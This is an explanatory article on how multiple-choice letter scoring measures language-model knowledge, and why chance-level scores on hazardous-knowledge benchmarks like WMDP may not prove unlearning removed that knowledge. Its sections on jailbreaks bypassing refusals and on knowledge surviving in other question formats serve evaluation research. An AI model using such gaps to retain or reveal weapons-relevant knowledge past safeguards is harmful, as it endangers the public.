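# Multiple-choice scores as evidence of what language models write, and of whether dangerous knowledge has been removed

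## Language models, multiple-choice tests and unlearning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers often use multiple-choice tests to measure a model's knowledge. They use the same sort of test to check unlearning, a family of techniques for removing chosen knowledge, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, from a finished model. Although users see only what a model writes, many of these tests don't have it write anything. Instead, the testing program compares the scores that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and counts the letter with the highest score as the model's answer.

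### From scores to text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. For the next position in a text it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. This raw score, the logit, can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

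Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be roughly 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the first token's probability to 88%, and raising it to 2 would cut that probability to 55%, but the order of the tokens would never change. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three has no effect. At temperature 1, a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as probable.

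A program turns these probabilities into text with a decoding rule, which chooses one token at a time. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule in Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues' *Text Generation* (2024), always chooses the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can differ; at temperatures near zero it behaves almost like greedy decoding. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Greedy decoding chooses "all", while sampling chooses "the" about one time in three. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, so every later probability depends on that choice.

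The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues point out in *Inside-Out* (2025) that greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer, because it picks only the most probable next token at each step. Suppose a model is about to name a city and gives "New" a probability of 0.40 and "Boston" 0.35. After "New", it gives "York" 0.50 and splits the rest among other endings. Greedy decoding produces "New York", which has a probability of 0.20, even though "Boston" has a probability of 0.35.

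### Base models and chat models

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or write more questions, since both continuations are common in its training text. To make a chat model, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and usually also train it to refuse some requests.

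A chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*. The chat template gives that sequence the form of a conversation, using fixed markers to show where each message begins and whether it belongs to the user, the model or the developer. The developer's message, called the system prompt, comes first and sets the model's general role. A marker at the end opens the model's turn; without it, some models continue the user's message instead of replying. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model but use different markers, and both perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

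A test question can therefore reach a chat model as bare text or inside the model's template. In LM Evaluation Harness, a common program for running benchmarks, testers turn the template on with a separate setting, according to its guide *Chat Templates*. A chatbot always puts the user's message inside the template, and often adds a long system prompt.

### Four-option tests

MMLU, the best-known test of this type, comes from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues' *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Its 15,908 questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Students collected them by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination. One mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The correct answer is 76. The prompt contains up to five solved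 examples, then the new question with its lettered options, then the word "Answer:". Hendrycks and colleagues took the most probable of the four letters as the model's choice.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which that choice is right. The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options. A model that picks letters at random scores near this level, and so does a model that always picks C, if the right answers are spread evenly across the letters. Luck also affects scores on short tests. On 100 questions, guessing scores between about 17% and 33% in 95% of runs.

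In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, and its three smaller versions scored within about a percentage point of chance. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, partly from educated guesses. Leading models had come close to that by mid-2024, so MMLU no longer distinguishes much between the best models. It is still a standard check in unlearning research, where researchers treat a steady score as evidence that a model has kept its general knowledge.

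Multiple-choice tests spread because they are easy to score. Hendrycks and colleagues considered testing written text, but chose a simpler format because they judged such text notoriously hard to evaluate, with no standard metric. A question about a city might have "NYC", "New York City" and a dozen longer phrasings as correct replies, and in 2020 no program that was cheap to run could reliably recognise them all. A list of options reduces the acceptable replies to one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe multiple-choice grading as fast, objective and easy to automate, though they argue against relying on it.

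### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. It first drew attention because of privacy law, as a way to erase particular records from a model trained on them. Developers describe the task with two datasets, a forget set representing the knowledge to remove and a retain set representing the knowledge to keep. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, express the aim as a weighted sum of two penalties, one for failing to forget and one for damaging what the model should keep. Too much weight on forgetting can make the model lose related knowledge or even its ability to write sensibly, while too little leaves the target knowledge in place.

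Unlearning is an attractive way to deal with hazardous knowledge because the other defences can fail. Most chat models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but a user who can train the model further can put it back. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that unlearning offers deeper protection because a jailbroken model can't reveal knowledge it no longer has. They accept that unlearning can also remove useful knowledge, since much of what helps an attacker in computer security also helps a defender. They suggest that developers could serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for vetted professionals.

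The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark consists of four-option questions that serve as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. After unlearning, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Results like these are the usual evidence that unlearning has worked.

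### Holding, picking and stating a fact

Someone who cannot name the capital of Washington State may still recognise Olympia on a list. Language models show similar gaps, so it helps to distinguish three abilities. A model holds a fact if the fact is present in its parameters, the numbers set by training, in a form that some prompt or measurement can reveal. It picks the fact if it chooses the right option from a list. It states the fact if it writes the fact in reply to a user's ordinary question.

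*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) gives the example of a model that may write "Seattle" as the capital of Washington State while giving "Olympia" a high probability. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first 17.2% of the time and among its top five candidates 57.9% of the time. Not all of the difference can be counted as stored knowledge, because five candidates are more likely than one to include the right answer by chance.

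Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested separately whether models held and knew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as holding a fact if, given the source text up to the point where the fact appears, it got most answers right when either finishing the sentence or answering a direct question. To count as knowing the fact, it had to get most answers right on each of four questions without that context, covering two phrasings and two directions. (One direction goes from the band Oasis to the club where it played its first gig; the other goes from the club to the band.) GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro held 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning before they answered, failed the test for knowing on roughly a quarter to a third. Reasoning first reduced the failures to 11–12%. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a model had to pass only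 one of two tasks to count as holding a fact but all four questions to count as knowing it.

The multiple-choice versions of the same questions allow a cleaner comparison. Of the facts it held, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in free writing when the question ran in its original direction and 74% when it was reversed. When the questions came with four options, the reversed ones were no harder than the originals for any of the 13 models in the study. The models could evidently pick out answers that they had trouble writing themselves.

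Gekhman and colleagues looked for knowledge in the internal activations of three small open models. They trained a simple classifier to judge from these activations whether a proposed answer was right. On 9% of about 1,700 questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to supply the right answer for the classifier to rank, so this result is closer to recognition than to recall, but it is still hard to explain if the models had no knowledge of those answers.

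A model may also hold the same fact separately for different question formats. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched for small groups of components that a model needs for one fact in one question format. For facts about countries' official languages, switching off such a group in a 7-billion-parameter model cut accuracy in the targeted format by 29–89%, and changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats by at most 8%. They also followed a model through its training and found that facts it could already produce in writing generally carried over to other formats far more often than facts it could only pick out or verify. They warn that unlearning aimed at one format may leave the fact intact in another, though they tested simple, well-known facts, and hazardous technical knowledge may behave differently.

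A model can also pick the right answer but fail to state it for reasons that have little to do with memory. Chandak and colleagues show a question on which DeepSeek v3 chose the right option, perhaps because it looked like the odd one out, but wrote a wrong answer when they removed the options. A chat model may instead hold a fact and pick it correctly, but refuse to state it.

Tests of unlearning mostly measure how well a model picks the right answer from a list. Fan and colleagues describe multiple-choice accuracy as the dominant measure and warn that it often overstates success, while Li and colleagues treat a low score on their benchmark as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge with classifiers trained on internal activations, which did only slightly better than chance. But the main reported score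 is still multiple-choice accuracy, and readers take it as evidence of what knowledge the model retains and what it would tell a user. *My Answer is C* (2024) documents that a chat model's top-scoring letter can differ from the option it names in its written reply, even when the options are in the prompt. A fall to 25% may mean that the knowledge has gone, or that unlearning has disrupted the scores of four letters at one position in the text.

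## How an answer is read from the option letters

Letter scoring, the method of counting the highest-scoring option letter as the model's answer, begins with a prompt such as this invented one:

```
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mars
C. Mercury
D. Earth
Answer:
```

The testing program runs the model once on this text, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary at the position after "Answer:". It looks up the logits of the four letters, finds the largest and compares that letter with the answer key. The model gets a mark if they match. Written as a formula, the choice for a prompt $x$ is

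$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(c \mid x) = \arg\max_{c \in \{A,B,C,D\}} z_c$$

where "arg max" means the letter with the highest value, $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of letter $c$ as the next token, and $z_c$ is its logit. The two versions agree at any temperature, because softmax keeps the tokens in the same order.

The formula picks the letter with the largest of the four numbers, even if that letter is unlikely. It therefore returns an answer every time, unless two letters tie exactly for the largest.

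### Letter mass

Suppose a chat model reads the question about planets and gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability | Share among the letters |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.55 | |
| Sure | 0.30 | |
| I | 0.12 | |
| C | 0.012 | 46% |
| A | 0.008 | 31% |
| B | 0.004 | 15% |
| D | 0.002 | 8% |
| all other tokens | 0.004 | |

The letter mass, the total probability of the option letters, is 0.012 + 0.008 + 0.004 + 0.002 = 0.026. Letter scoring returns C, which is marked correct. Greedy decoding would start the reply with "The", and sampling at a temperature of 1 would start it with one of the four letters about once in 38 attempts. The reply might go on to name Mercury or another planet, and we can't tell which from the letter scores alone.

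Many programs also rescale the letter probabilities to add up to 1, by dividing each by the letter mass. *PalmX 2025* (Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues, 2025) describes this step in the scoring for a competition on Arabic and Islamic culture. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how small details of the prompt affect letter scoring, treats the rescaled figure as the model's confidence. In the example that figure is 0.012 / 0.026, or 46%, although the model gave C a probability of only 1.2%. A second model that would always write a letter, with probabilities of 0.31, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.08, would get the same answer and the same confidence.

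A low letter mass also means that a change users would never notice can alter the result. Here C's logit is 0.4 higher than A's. If further training raised A's probability from 0.008 to 0.013, the model's answer would switch from C to A and be marked wrong, while the chance of a reply starting with "The" would hardly change.

A model's accuracy is not evidence of how much probability it puts on the option letters. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested a 7-billion-parameter chat model, Olmo 7B Instruct, with and without three solved examples in the prompt. The chosen letter took nearly all the probability only when the examples were included, but overall accuracy was similar either way.

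### Choices in the set-up

The usual way to raise the letter mass is to give the model solved examples, often called few-shot examples. Each one ends with "Answer:" and a letter, so the model has a pattern to continue. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* shows why they are needed with a biology question on which the right letter scores highest of the four, but "Zygote" is the most probable token overall. The examples can also improve accuracy. In *Mind the Gap*, five of them raised the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9% to 65.8%.

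The tester must also decide which token counts as the letter. Most vocabularies have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front (numbers 35 and 423 in Llama 3.1). Published studies use both, depending on how the prompt ends. If it ends with a space after "Answer:", the program reads the plain letter, the same token that labels the option in the list. If it ends at the colon, the program reads the token with the space, which matches how the tokenizer would normally split "Answer: D".

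*Mind the Gap* tests 15 models in two ways, reading either the plain letter or the letter and the space before it as one token. Including the space raised every model's MMLU accuracy, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and the gap reached 11.7 points for one large model on another test. The choice of token also changed which model ranked first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored highest with the plain letter (82.3%, against 81.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B), but Qwen scored highest when the space was included (83.2% against 82.6%). When the options were numbered from 1 to 4, Llama 3.1 8B scored the same either way, because its tokenizer always splits the space from the digit.

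A model can also spread its probability over several near-identical tokens. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ended their prompts with an opening bracket so that the model would put its probability on the bare letter. When they numbered the options instead, the model still put significant probability on forms such as "1:" and "one", and they had to add the probabilities of these forms together.

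For chat models, *Mind the Gap* uses the chat template with a system prompt that requires a single letter, and starts the model's turn with "Answer:". A letter is then a far more natural next token than it would be after an ordinary user's question. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, found that letter scoring agreed much better with human readers of the written replies when the prompt required a fixed answer format.

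### The evaluation harness

EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, develops LM Evaluation Harness. The standard layout in EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* contains the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". By default, the harness puts a space between the prompt and the answer (*Your First Task*), so for most models it scores the letter together with the space before it. The chat template is off by default (*entry points*), so a chat model receives the question as bare text unless the tester changes the setting.

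The harness computes the logarithm of each letter's probability given the prompt and ranks the letters by these values. Because all four letters share one prompt, a single run of the model can produce every value. Each value comes with a yes-or-no flag called "is_greedy", listed in EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture*, which records whether greedy decoding would have produced that letter. In the planet example, the flag would be "no" for all four letters, but C would still rank first and the model would be marked correct. The harness also reports a second accuracy figure that adjusts for the length of the options, but the adjustment changes nothing when the options are single letters.

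The harness did not always work this way. In 2023 users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that LLaMA scored well below the MMLU figures in its own paper. Hugging Face ran three programs on the same questions and got three sets of results:

| Model | Original MMLU program | Stanford's HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
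| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The original program compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, took the model's most probable token and marked it correct only if it was the right letter, so "Zygote" would have scored nothing. The harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each a letter followed by the text of its option. The prompts also differed slightly. Falcon 40B scored higher than LLaMA 65B on the harness but clearly lower on the other two. The first two columns are close, which suggests that with five examples in the prompt, these models' most probable token was nearly always a letter.

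EleutherAI's contributors then changed the harness to match the original program, but this did not make all published scores comparable. A year later, Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that developers were still reporting MMLU results from non-standard prompts.

### Preferences for particular letters

A model may tend to choose a particular letter regardless of the question. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested models on 1,000 MMLU questions, with each letter correct for 250 of them. LLaMA 30B chose A on 34.6% of the questions and D on 15.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, on 32.3%.

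The researchers then moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same position. With all of them at A, LLaMA 30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, and with all of them at D it fell to 41.2%. Llama 2 70B's accuracy varied less, from 61.5% to 68.6%. All 20 models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of these swings is a poor guide to current models.

This pattern could arise because the model favours the letter A itself or because it favours whichever option comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated the two explanations by relabelling the options in scrambled order, so that the first option might carry the letter C, and by removing the letters altogether. They measured bias by calculating how often a model found the right answer when it was under each letter, then taking the standard deviation of those rates. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points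 normally, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 without letters, so its preference was mostly for the letters. Some other models, including LLaMA 30B, also kept a marked preference for certain positions. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was told to consider the options without bias, the standard deviation was slightly higher, at 6.1.

One remedy is to ask each question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter, and to average the probabilities for each option. This costs four times as much. Zheng and colleagues propose a cheaper correction, which treats the observed probability of a letter as a product:

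$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option})$$

The first factor is the model's standing preference for the letter, and the second is its preference for the option's content. The method estimates the standing preference by rotating the options on about 5% of the questions, then divides it out of the letter probabilities on the rest.

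The correction can change the answer in the planet example. Suppose the model's preference for each letter, regardless of the option's content, is 40% for C and 20% for each of the others. Dividing the rescaled shares by these figures and rescaling again gives A 40%, C 30%, B 20% and D 10%. The model's answer changes from Mercury (C) to Venus (A), so its original answer reflected a preference for the letter C rather than knowledge that Mercury is closest to the Sun.

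In a total over many questions, such preferences largely disappear if the correct answers are spread evenly. When *Mind the Gap* shuffled the options of MMLU at random five times, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B varied by only about one point. A model that always picks B scores exactly the share of keys that are B, which is 31% if 31 of 100 answers are B. More generally, if a model picks letter $c$ on a share $r_c$ of the questions, and its picks have nothing to do with the right answers, its expected accuracy is

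$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{c} r_c \, k_c$$

where $k_c$ is the share of keys that are $c$. When every $k_c$ is one quarter, the sum is 25% whatever the model's preferences are.

An unlearned model that scores 25% may therefore be stuck on one letter, which testers can check by counting how often each letter wins.

### Matching letters to options

Even without any such preference, a model needs more than knowledge of the fact to score well. It must work out that Mercury is the right answer, find that Mercury is labeled C, and raise the score of C. Researchers use the term "symbol binding" for the ability to link an answer to its label, and some models lack this ability.

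Wiegreffe and colleagues built a test that requires little besides matching an answer to its letter. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Every model in the study got all the questions right when it could write the colour, but some did badly when they had to choose a letter. The researchers also tested saved versions of the Olmo 7B base model from different stages of its training. Accuracy on the colour test rose from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, when some of these versions still did poorly on harder tests.

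The same weakness can hide knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% by letter, no better than guessing, but 32% when they scored the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. They suspect that small models fail at answering by letter because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is hard for a neural network. The colour test supports this explanation, since Olmo learned the skill with only 7 billion parameters.

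Both groups then looked inside the models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the largest Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues found heads that carry information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. Other heads, which they called "correct letter" heads, use this information to find the matching letter in the list and raise its logit. They identified 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, that directly raise the correct letter's logit. To test what these components do, the researchers copied their activity from a run on one question into a run on another, and the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

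Wiegreffe and colleagues used the same copying method on Olmo 7B Instruct, with two versions of each question that differed only in the position of the correct option. They copied the model's internal state at the end of the prompt from one version to the other. The chosen letter first switched when they copied the state at layer 24 of 32, and a single attention head in that layer accounted for most of the effect. Later layers raised the probability of the chosen letter.

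The mechanism is partly specific to the usual labels. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first raised the scores of A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct labels only at layer 29. Lieberum and colleagues had given a simplified description of the "correct letter" heads, roughly that they look up the nth item in a list. With random letters as labels, that description recovered only a third to a half of the heads' effect, so it is incomplete.

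If so few components turn an answer into a letter, damage to them could push a model's score to chance while leaving its knowledge intact. A steady MMLU score after unlearning is good evidence against general damage of this kind, because MMLU uses the same letters. But the model might still stop linking letters to options only when a question concerns a hazardous topic. Testers could check for this with a version of the colour test that states the answer in the prompt, using the vocabulary of the forget set, to see whether the model still chooses the matching letter.

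### The case for letter scoring

The first reason this method remains so common despite these complications is that it takes little compute. The model processes each prompt once and writes nothing, whereas a written reply of 200 tokens takes about 200 successive steps. For the 14,042 test questions of MMLU, that means about 14,000 steps instead of 2.8 million, although each extra step takes less compute than reading the prompt. The saving is especially important to researchers who compare dozens of unlearning settings, because each setting has its own modified model to test.

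The result is also repeatable. The harness does not sample from the model, so two laboratories that use the same model, prompt and settings should get the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Nobody has to interpret a reply either, which is why *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions and the harness to test graduate mathematics.

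Scoring letters also prevents the length of an option from affecting the result. When a program compares the full text of the options, a long answer tends to have a lower probability than a short one because it contains more tokens. Alwajih and colleagues scored only the labels for this reason. Letter probabilities also let a tester see the right answer becoming more likely before it becomes the most likely option, while a written answer is usually just right or wrong.

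When the test covers hazardous knowledge, this method also means that the model never has to write anything dangerous and does not automatically lose marks for refusing. A chat model that would begin its reply with "I can't help" still gives scores to A, B, C and D, and these may show that it recognises the right answer. A tester who marked written replies could mistake the refusal for ignorance. Refusal training might still distort the letter scores, but the tester will have an answer to mark.

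Letter scoring needs access to next-token scores, which many commercial services do not provide. According to its guide to chat templates, the harness runs multiple-choice tests only through interfaces that complete plain text, not those that accept a list of chat messages. Letter scoring also does not let a model reason before it answers, a limitation that Molfese and colleagues consider increasingly important. It therefore suits open models that answer without reasoning first, the kind most unlearning studies use.

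The method's most distinctive use is on models that cannot yet follow instructions, because even a base model that would not answer the question in writing gives a score to each letter after "Answer:". Developers can therefore track a model's knowledge during pretraining. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) still uses the harness to score answer options by their probabilities in saved versions of several base models. However, a model early in its training may not have learned to link letters to options. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format*, report that many small or untuned models can select the right answer text but still fail to give its letter. They propose first training such a model briefly on separate multiple-choice questions, which improved its letter choices on all but one of their test sets.

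## Other ways to score the same question, and how far the totals move

Testers can leave out the answer letters if they doubt that a model can link answers to letters, or let the model write its answer if they care about what users would see. Either choice can change the total score, even though the model's parameters stay the same.

### Scoring the text of each option

In cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question and the word "Answer:" but no list of options. For each option, the program appends the option's text to this prompt and computes the probability the model assigns to that text. The options never appear together in a prompt, so their order cannot affect the result.

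Most options are several tokens long, so the program adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a_i^j$ is token $j$ of option $i$, and $a_i^{<j}$ stands for the tokens before it. The simplest rule picks the option with the highest sum, which favours short options. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* compares two common corrections:

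$$s_i^{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_i}{|a_i|} \qquad\qquad s_i^{\text{PMI}} = \ell_i - \log P(a_i)$$

Dividing an option's log-probability by its number of characters, $|a_i|$, removes most of the penalty for length. Some programs divide by the number of tokens instead. The other correction, pointwise mutual information (PMI), subtracts the option's log-probability without the question. This measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common.

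The rules can disagree. Suppose a model gets the question "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" and gives these invented values:

| Option | Sum | Characters | Sum per character | Log-probability without the question | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | **−2.0** | 6 | −0.33 | −9.0 | 7.0 |
| Carbon dioxide | −2.8 | 14 | **−0.20** | −11.0 | 8.2 |
| Nitrogen | −4.0 | 8 | −0.50 | −13.0 | **9.0** |
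| Helium | −7.5 | 6 | −1.25 | −12.0 | 4.5 |

The plain sum picks oxygen, and the sum per character picks carbon dioxide, the correct answer. PMI picks nitrogen because the model so rarely produces that word unprompted that even a modest probability counts as a large rise.

Cloze scoring has other weaknesses that no correction removes. A model that is more likely to write "CO2" gives less probability to the option "carbon dioxide". A question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" makes no sense without its options. But cloze scoring also prevents the model from finding the answer by comparing the options and discarding the odd ones, which is one reason a cloze version of some WMDP questions exists. A hybrid format lists the options without letters and then scores their full text, so the model can compare them but doesn't have to answer with a letter.

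Cloze scoring works best for small models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* judges scoring set-ups by whether scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models in a stable order. When two set-ups for 2-billion-parameter models differed only in format, cloze scoring did better 76% of the time and the lettered format did better 20% of the time. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Three models is a small sample, but the trend fits the earlier evidence that models learn to use option letters only after a lot of training.

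### Requiring the letter to beat every other token

A stricter rule keeps the lettered prompt but compares the right letter, $c^*$, with the whole vocabulary $V$. The model gets a mark only if

$$\arg\max_{t \in V} P(t \mid x) = c^*$$

Stanford's HELM applied this rule in the 2023 leaderboard comparison. In the planet example, the model would get no mark because "The" was more probable than C.

With the same prompt and the same letter tokens, this total can never exceed the letter-scoring total, because a letter that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. The difference between the totals is the share of questions on which the right letter is the most probable of the four letters but some other token is more probable. A tester can calculate this share using the "is_greedy" flag, which LM Evaluation Harness already records.

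The stricter rule has no 25% floor. A model that never begins its reply with an answer letter scores zero, so the tester can see that something is wrong with the format. Letter scoring might give the same model 25%, which looks like ignorance. But the stricter rule also gives zero to a model that was about to write "The answer is C".

### Letting the model write, then finding its answer

In generate-and-extract, the model sees the question and all the options, as in letter scoring, but it writes a reply and may reason before choosing. A second program then looks for the chosen option in the text. Generate-and-extract is often the only method available for commercial models. Raimondi and colleagues scored open models by the length-normalised probability of each option and closed models by their written replies, so any comparison between the two groups in their results also compares two scoring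 methods.

A reply may be cut off before it reaches an answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3 8B school mathematics problems with different limits on the length of its replies. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with 1,024. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in RedSage-Bench, one of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks they audited. The benchmark's own program stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 35B produced a line break in its reasoning before it gave an answer, so it scored 0.0%. Without the stop, it scored 85.9%.

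A pattern rule, which searches a complete reply for wording such as "the answer is C", takes the least computation of any way to find the answer. *ABCD* (2026) reports that such a rule matched over 95% of replies from most models but only 70–80% from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting such as missing spaces. Failure rates vary much more among small models. On MMLU, the pattern rule in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found no answer in 0.1% of replies from Gemma 3 12B, 21.8% from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 94.1% from EuroLLM 1.7B.

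A rule that falls back on looser patterns misses fewer replies but records answers that the model never gave. Berriche and colleagues used one such rule for comparison. It looks first for an explicit "Answer: C", then for a line with only a letter on it, then for a line that begins with A, B, C or D, and finally for any letter standing alone. Because it ignores capitalisation, it would read the "a" in "Mercury, a small rocky planet" as option A, which was Venus. It would also count a refusal that begins "As an AI" as A, and so mark it correct on about a quarter of the questions.

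Testers must also decide how to score replies in which they find no answer. They can mark them wrong, leave them out, or assign a random letter, as *ABCD* does. Berriche and colleagues report that, on a multiple-choice task about cyber threats, Llama 3.3 70B was right on 66.1% of the replies that the scoring program could read. The program could read just 37% of the replies, so the model was right on only 24.7% of all the questions, which looks like guessing. With a new set-up and a better program for reading answers, the same model scored 65.6%.

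### Trained extractors and judges

Testers can use a second language model instead of a pattern rule to find the answer in a reply. Molfese and colleagues compared xFinder, a pair of models trained for this task, with human readers on 1,000 replies from eight small models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when two readers always agree.

| Reader | Fixed answer format | No format required | Step-by-step reasoning |
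|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | 97.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 98.4 | 95.8 | 89.7 |
| Another human | 98.7 | 98.2 | 97.0 |

When the prompt fixed the format, all the readers did about equally well. Replies with reasoning were harder for both programs to read. On MMLU questions, the pattern rule missed 8.2% of those replies, compared with 0.6% when the format was fixed.

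xFinder's mistakes mostly came from finding an answer where the human readers saw none. One model argued that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers recorded no valid answer, though a stricter marker might simply accept B. When Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies with this sort of contradiction, the larger xFinder model flagged only 1.9% of them.

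The extractor also tended to answer the question itself. When a reply committed to no option, it still named one in up to 58.9% of cases on MMLU questions, and about two thirds of those choices were correct. This is a particular danger in tests of unlearning, because an unlearned model may give a muddled reply and an extractor that still has the removed knowledge could supply the right answer.

General-purpose models can extract answers better if they have strict instructions. Berriche and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to copy the stated answer without correcting or inferring it. It agreed with human checkers on all 80 replies in a random sample and on 113 of 120 chosen to be difficult. It disagreed with a pattern rule on about 12% of multiple-choice replies, and on those a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly always agreed with GPT-5.4. But in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier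 Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), human checks showed that an automated judge gave too much credit on multiple-choice questions, so the researchers went back to a pattern rule, which failed on only 1.5% of 345,600 replies.

The method used to read answers from a model's replies can affect the score as much as the choice between letters and text. Verma applied three pattern-matching rules to the same replies to the mathematics problems and got scores of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%.

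### How far the totals move

The gap between letter scoring and written answers is usually small. Molfese and colleagues tested eight models on MMLU questions. When no answer format was required, average accuracy was 58.3% by letter, 57.8% with the pattern rule and 59.7% with xFinder. With a fixed format, the three figures were within 0.3 points of each other. The gap can be larger for a single model, however, and methods with equal totals can still disagree on individual questions.

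Verma shows how large the gap can become. He ran Qwen3 14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

| Prompt | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples | Written answer | 77.2% |
| Chat template, five examples | Written answer | 75.2% |
| Bare text, five examples | Option probabilities | 75.8% |
| Chat template | Letter probabilities at the first position | 21.1% |

The low score came from combining the chat template with a scoring rule that works only if the model gives a letter immediately. Verma attributes the score to this mismatch rather than to missing knowledge. When the prompt was bare text, scoring by probability came within two points of the written answers, so the method alone was not the problem. Starting the model's turn with "Answer:", as *Mind the Gap* does, avoids the mismatch.

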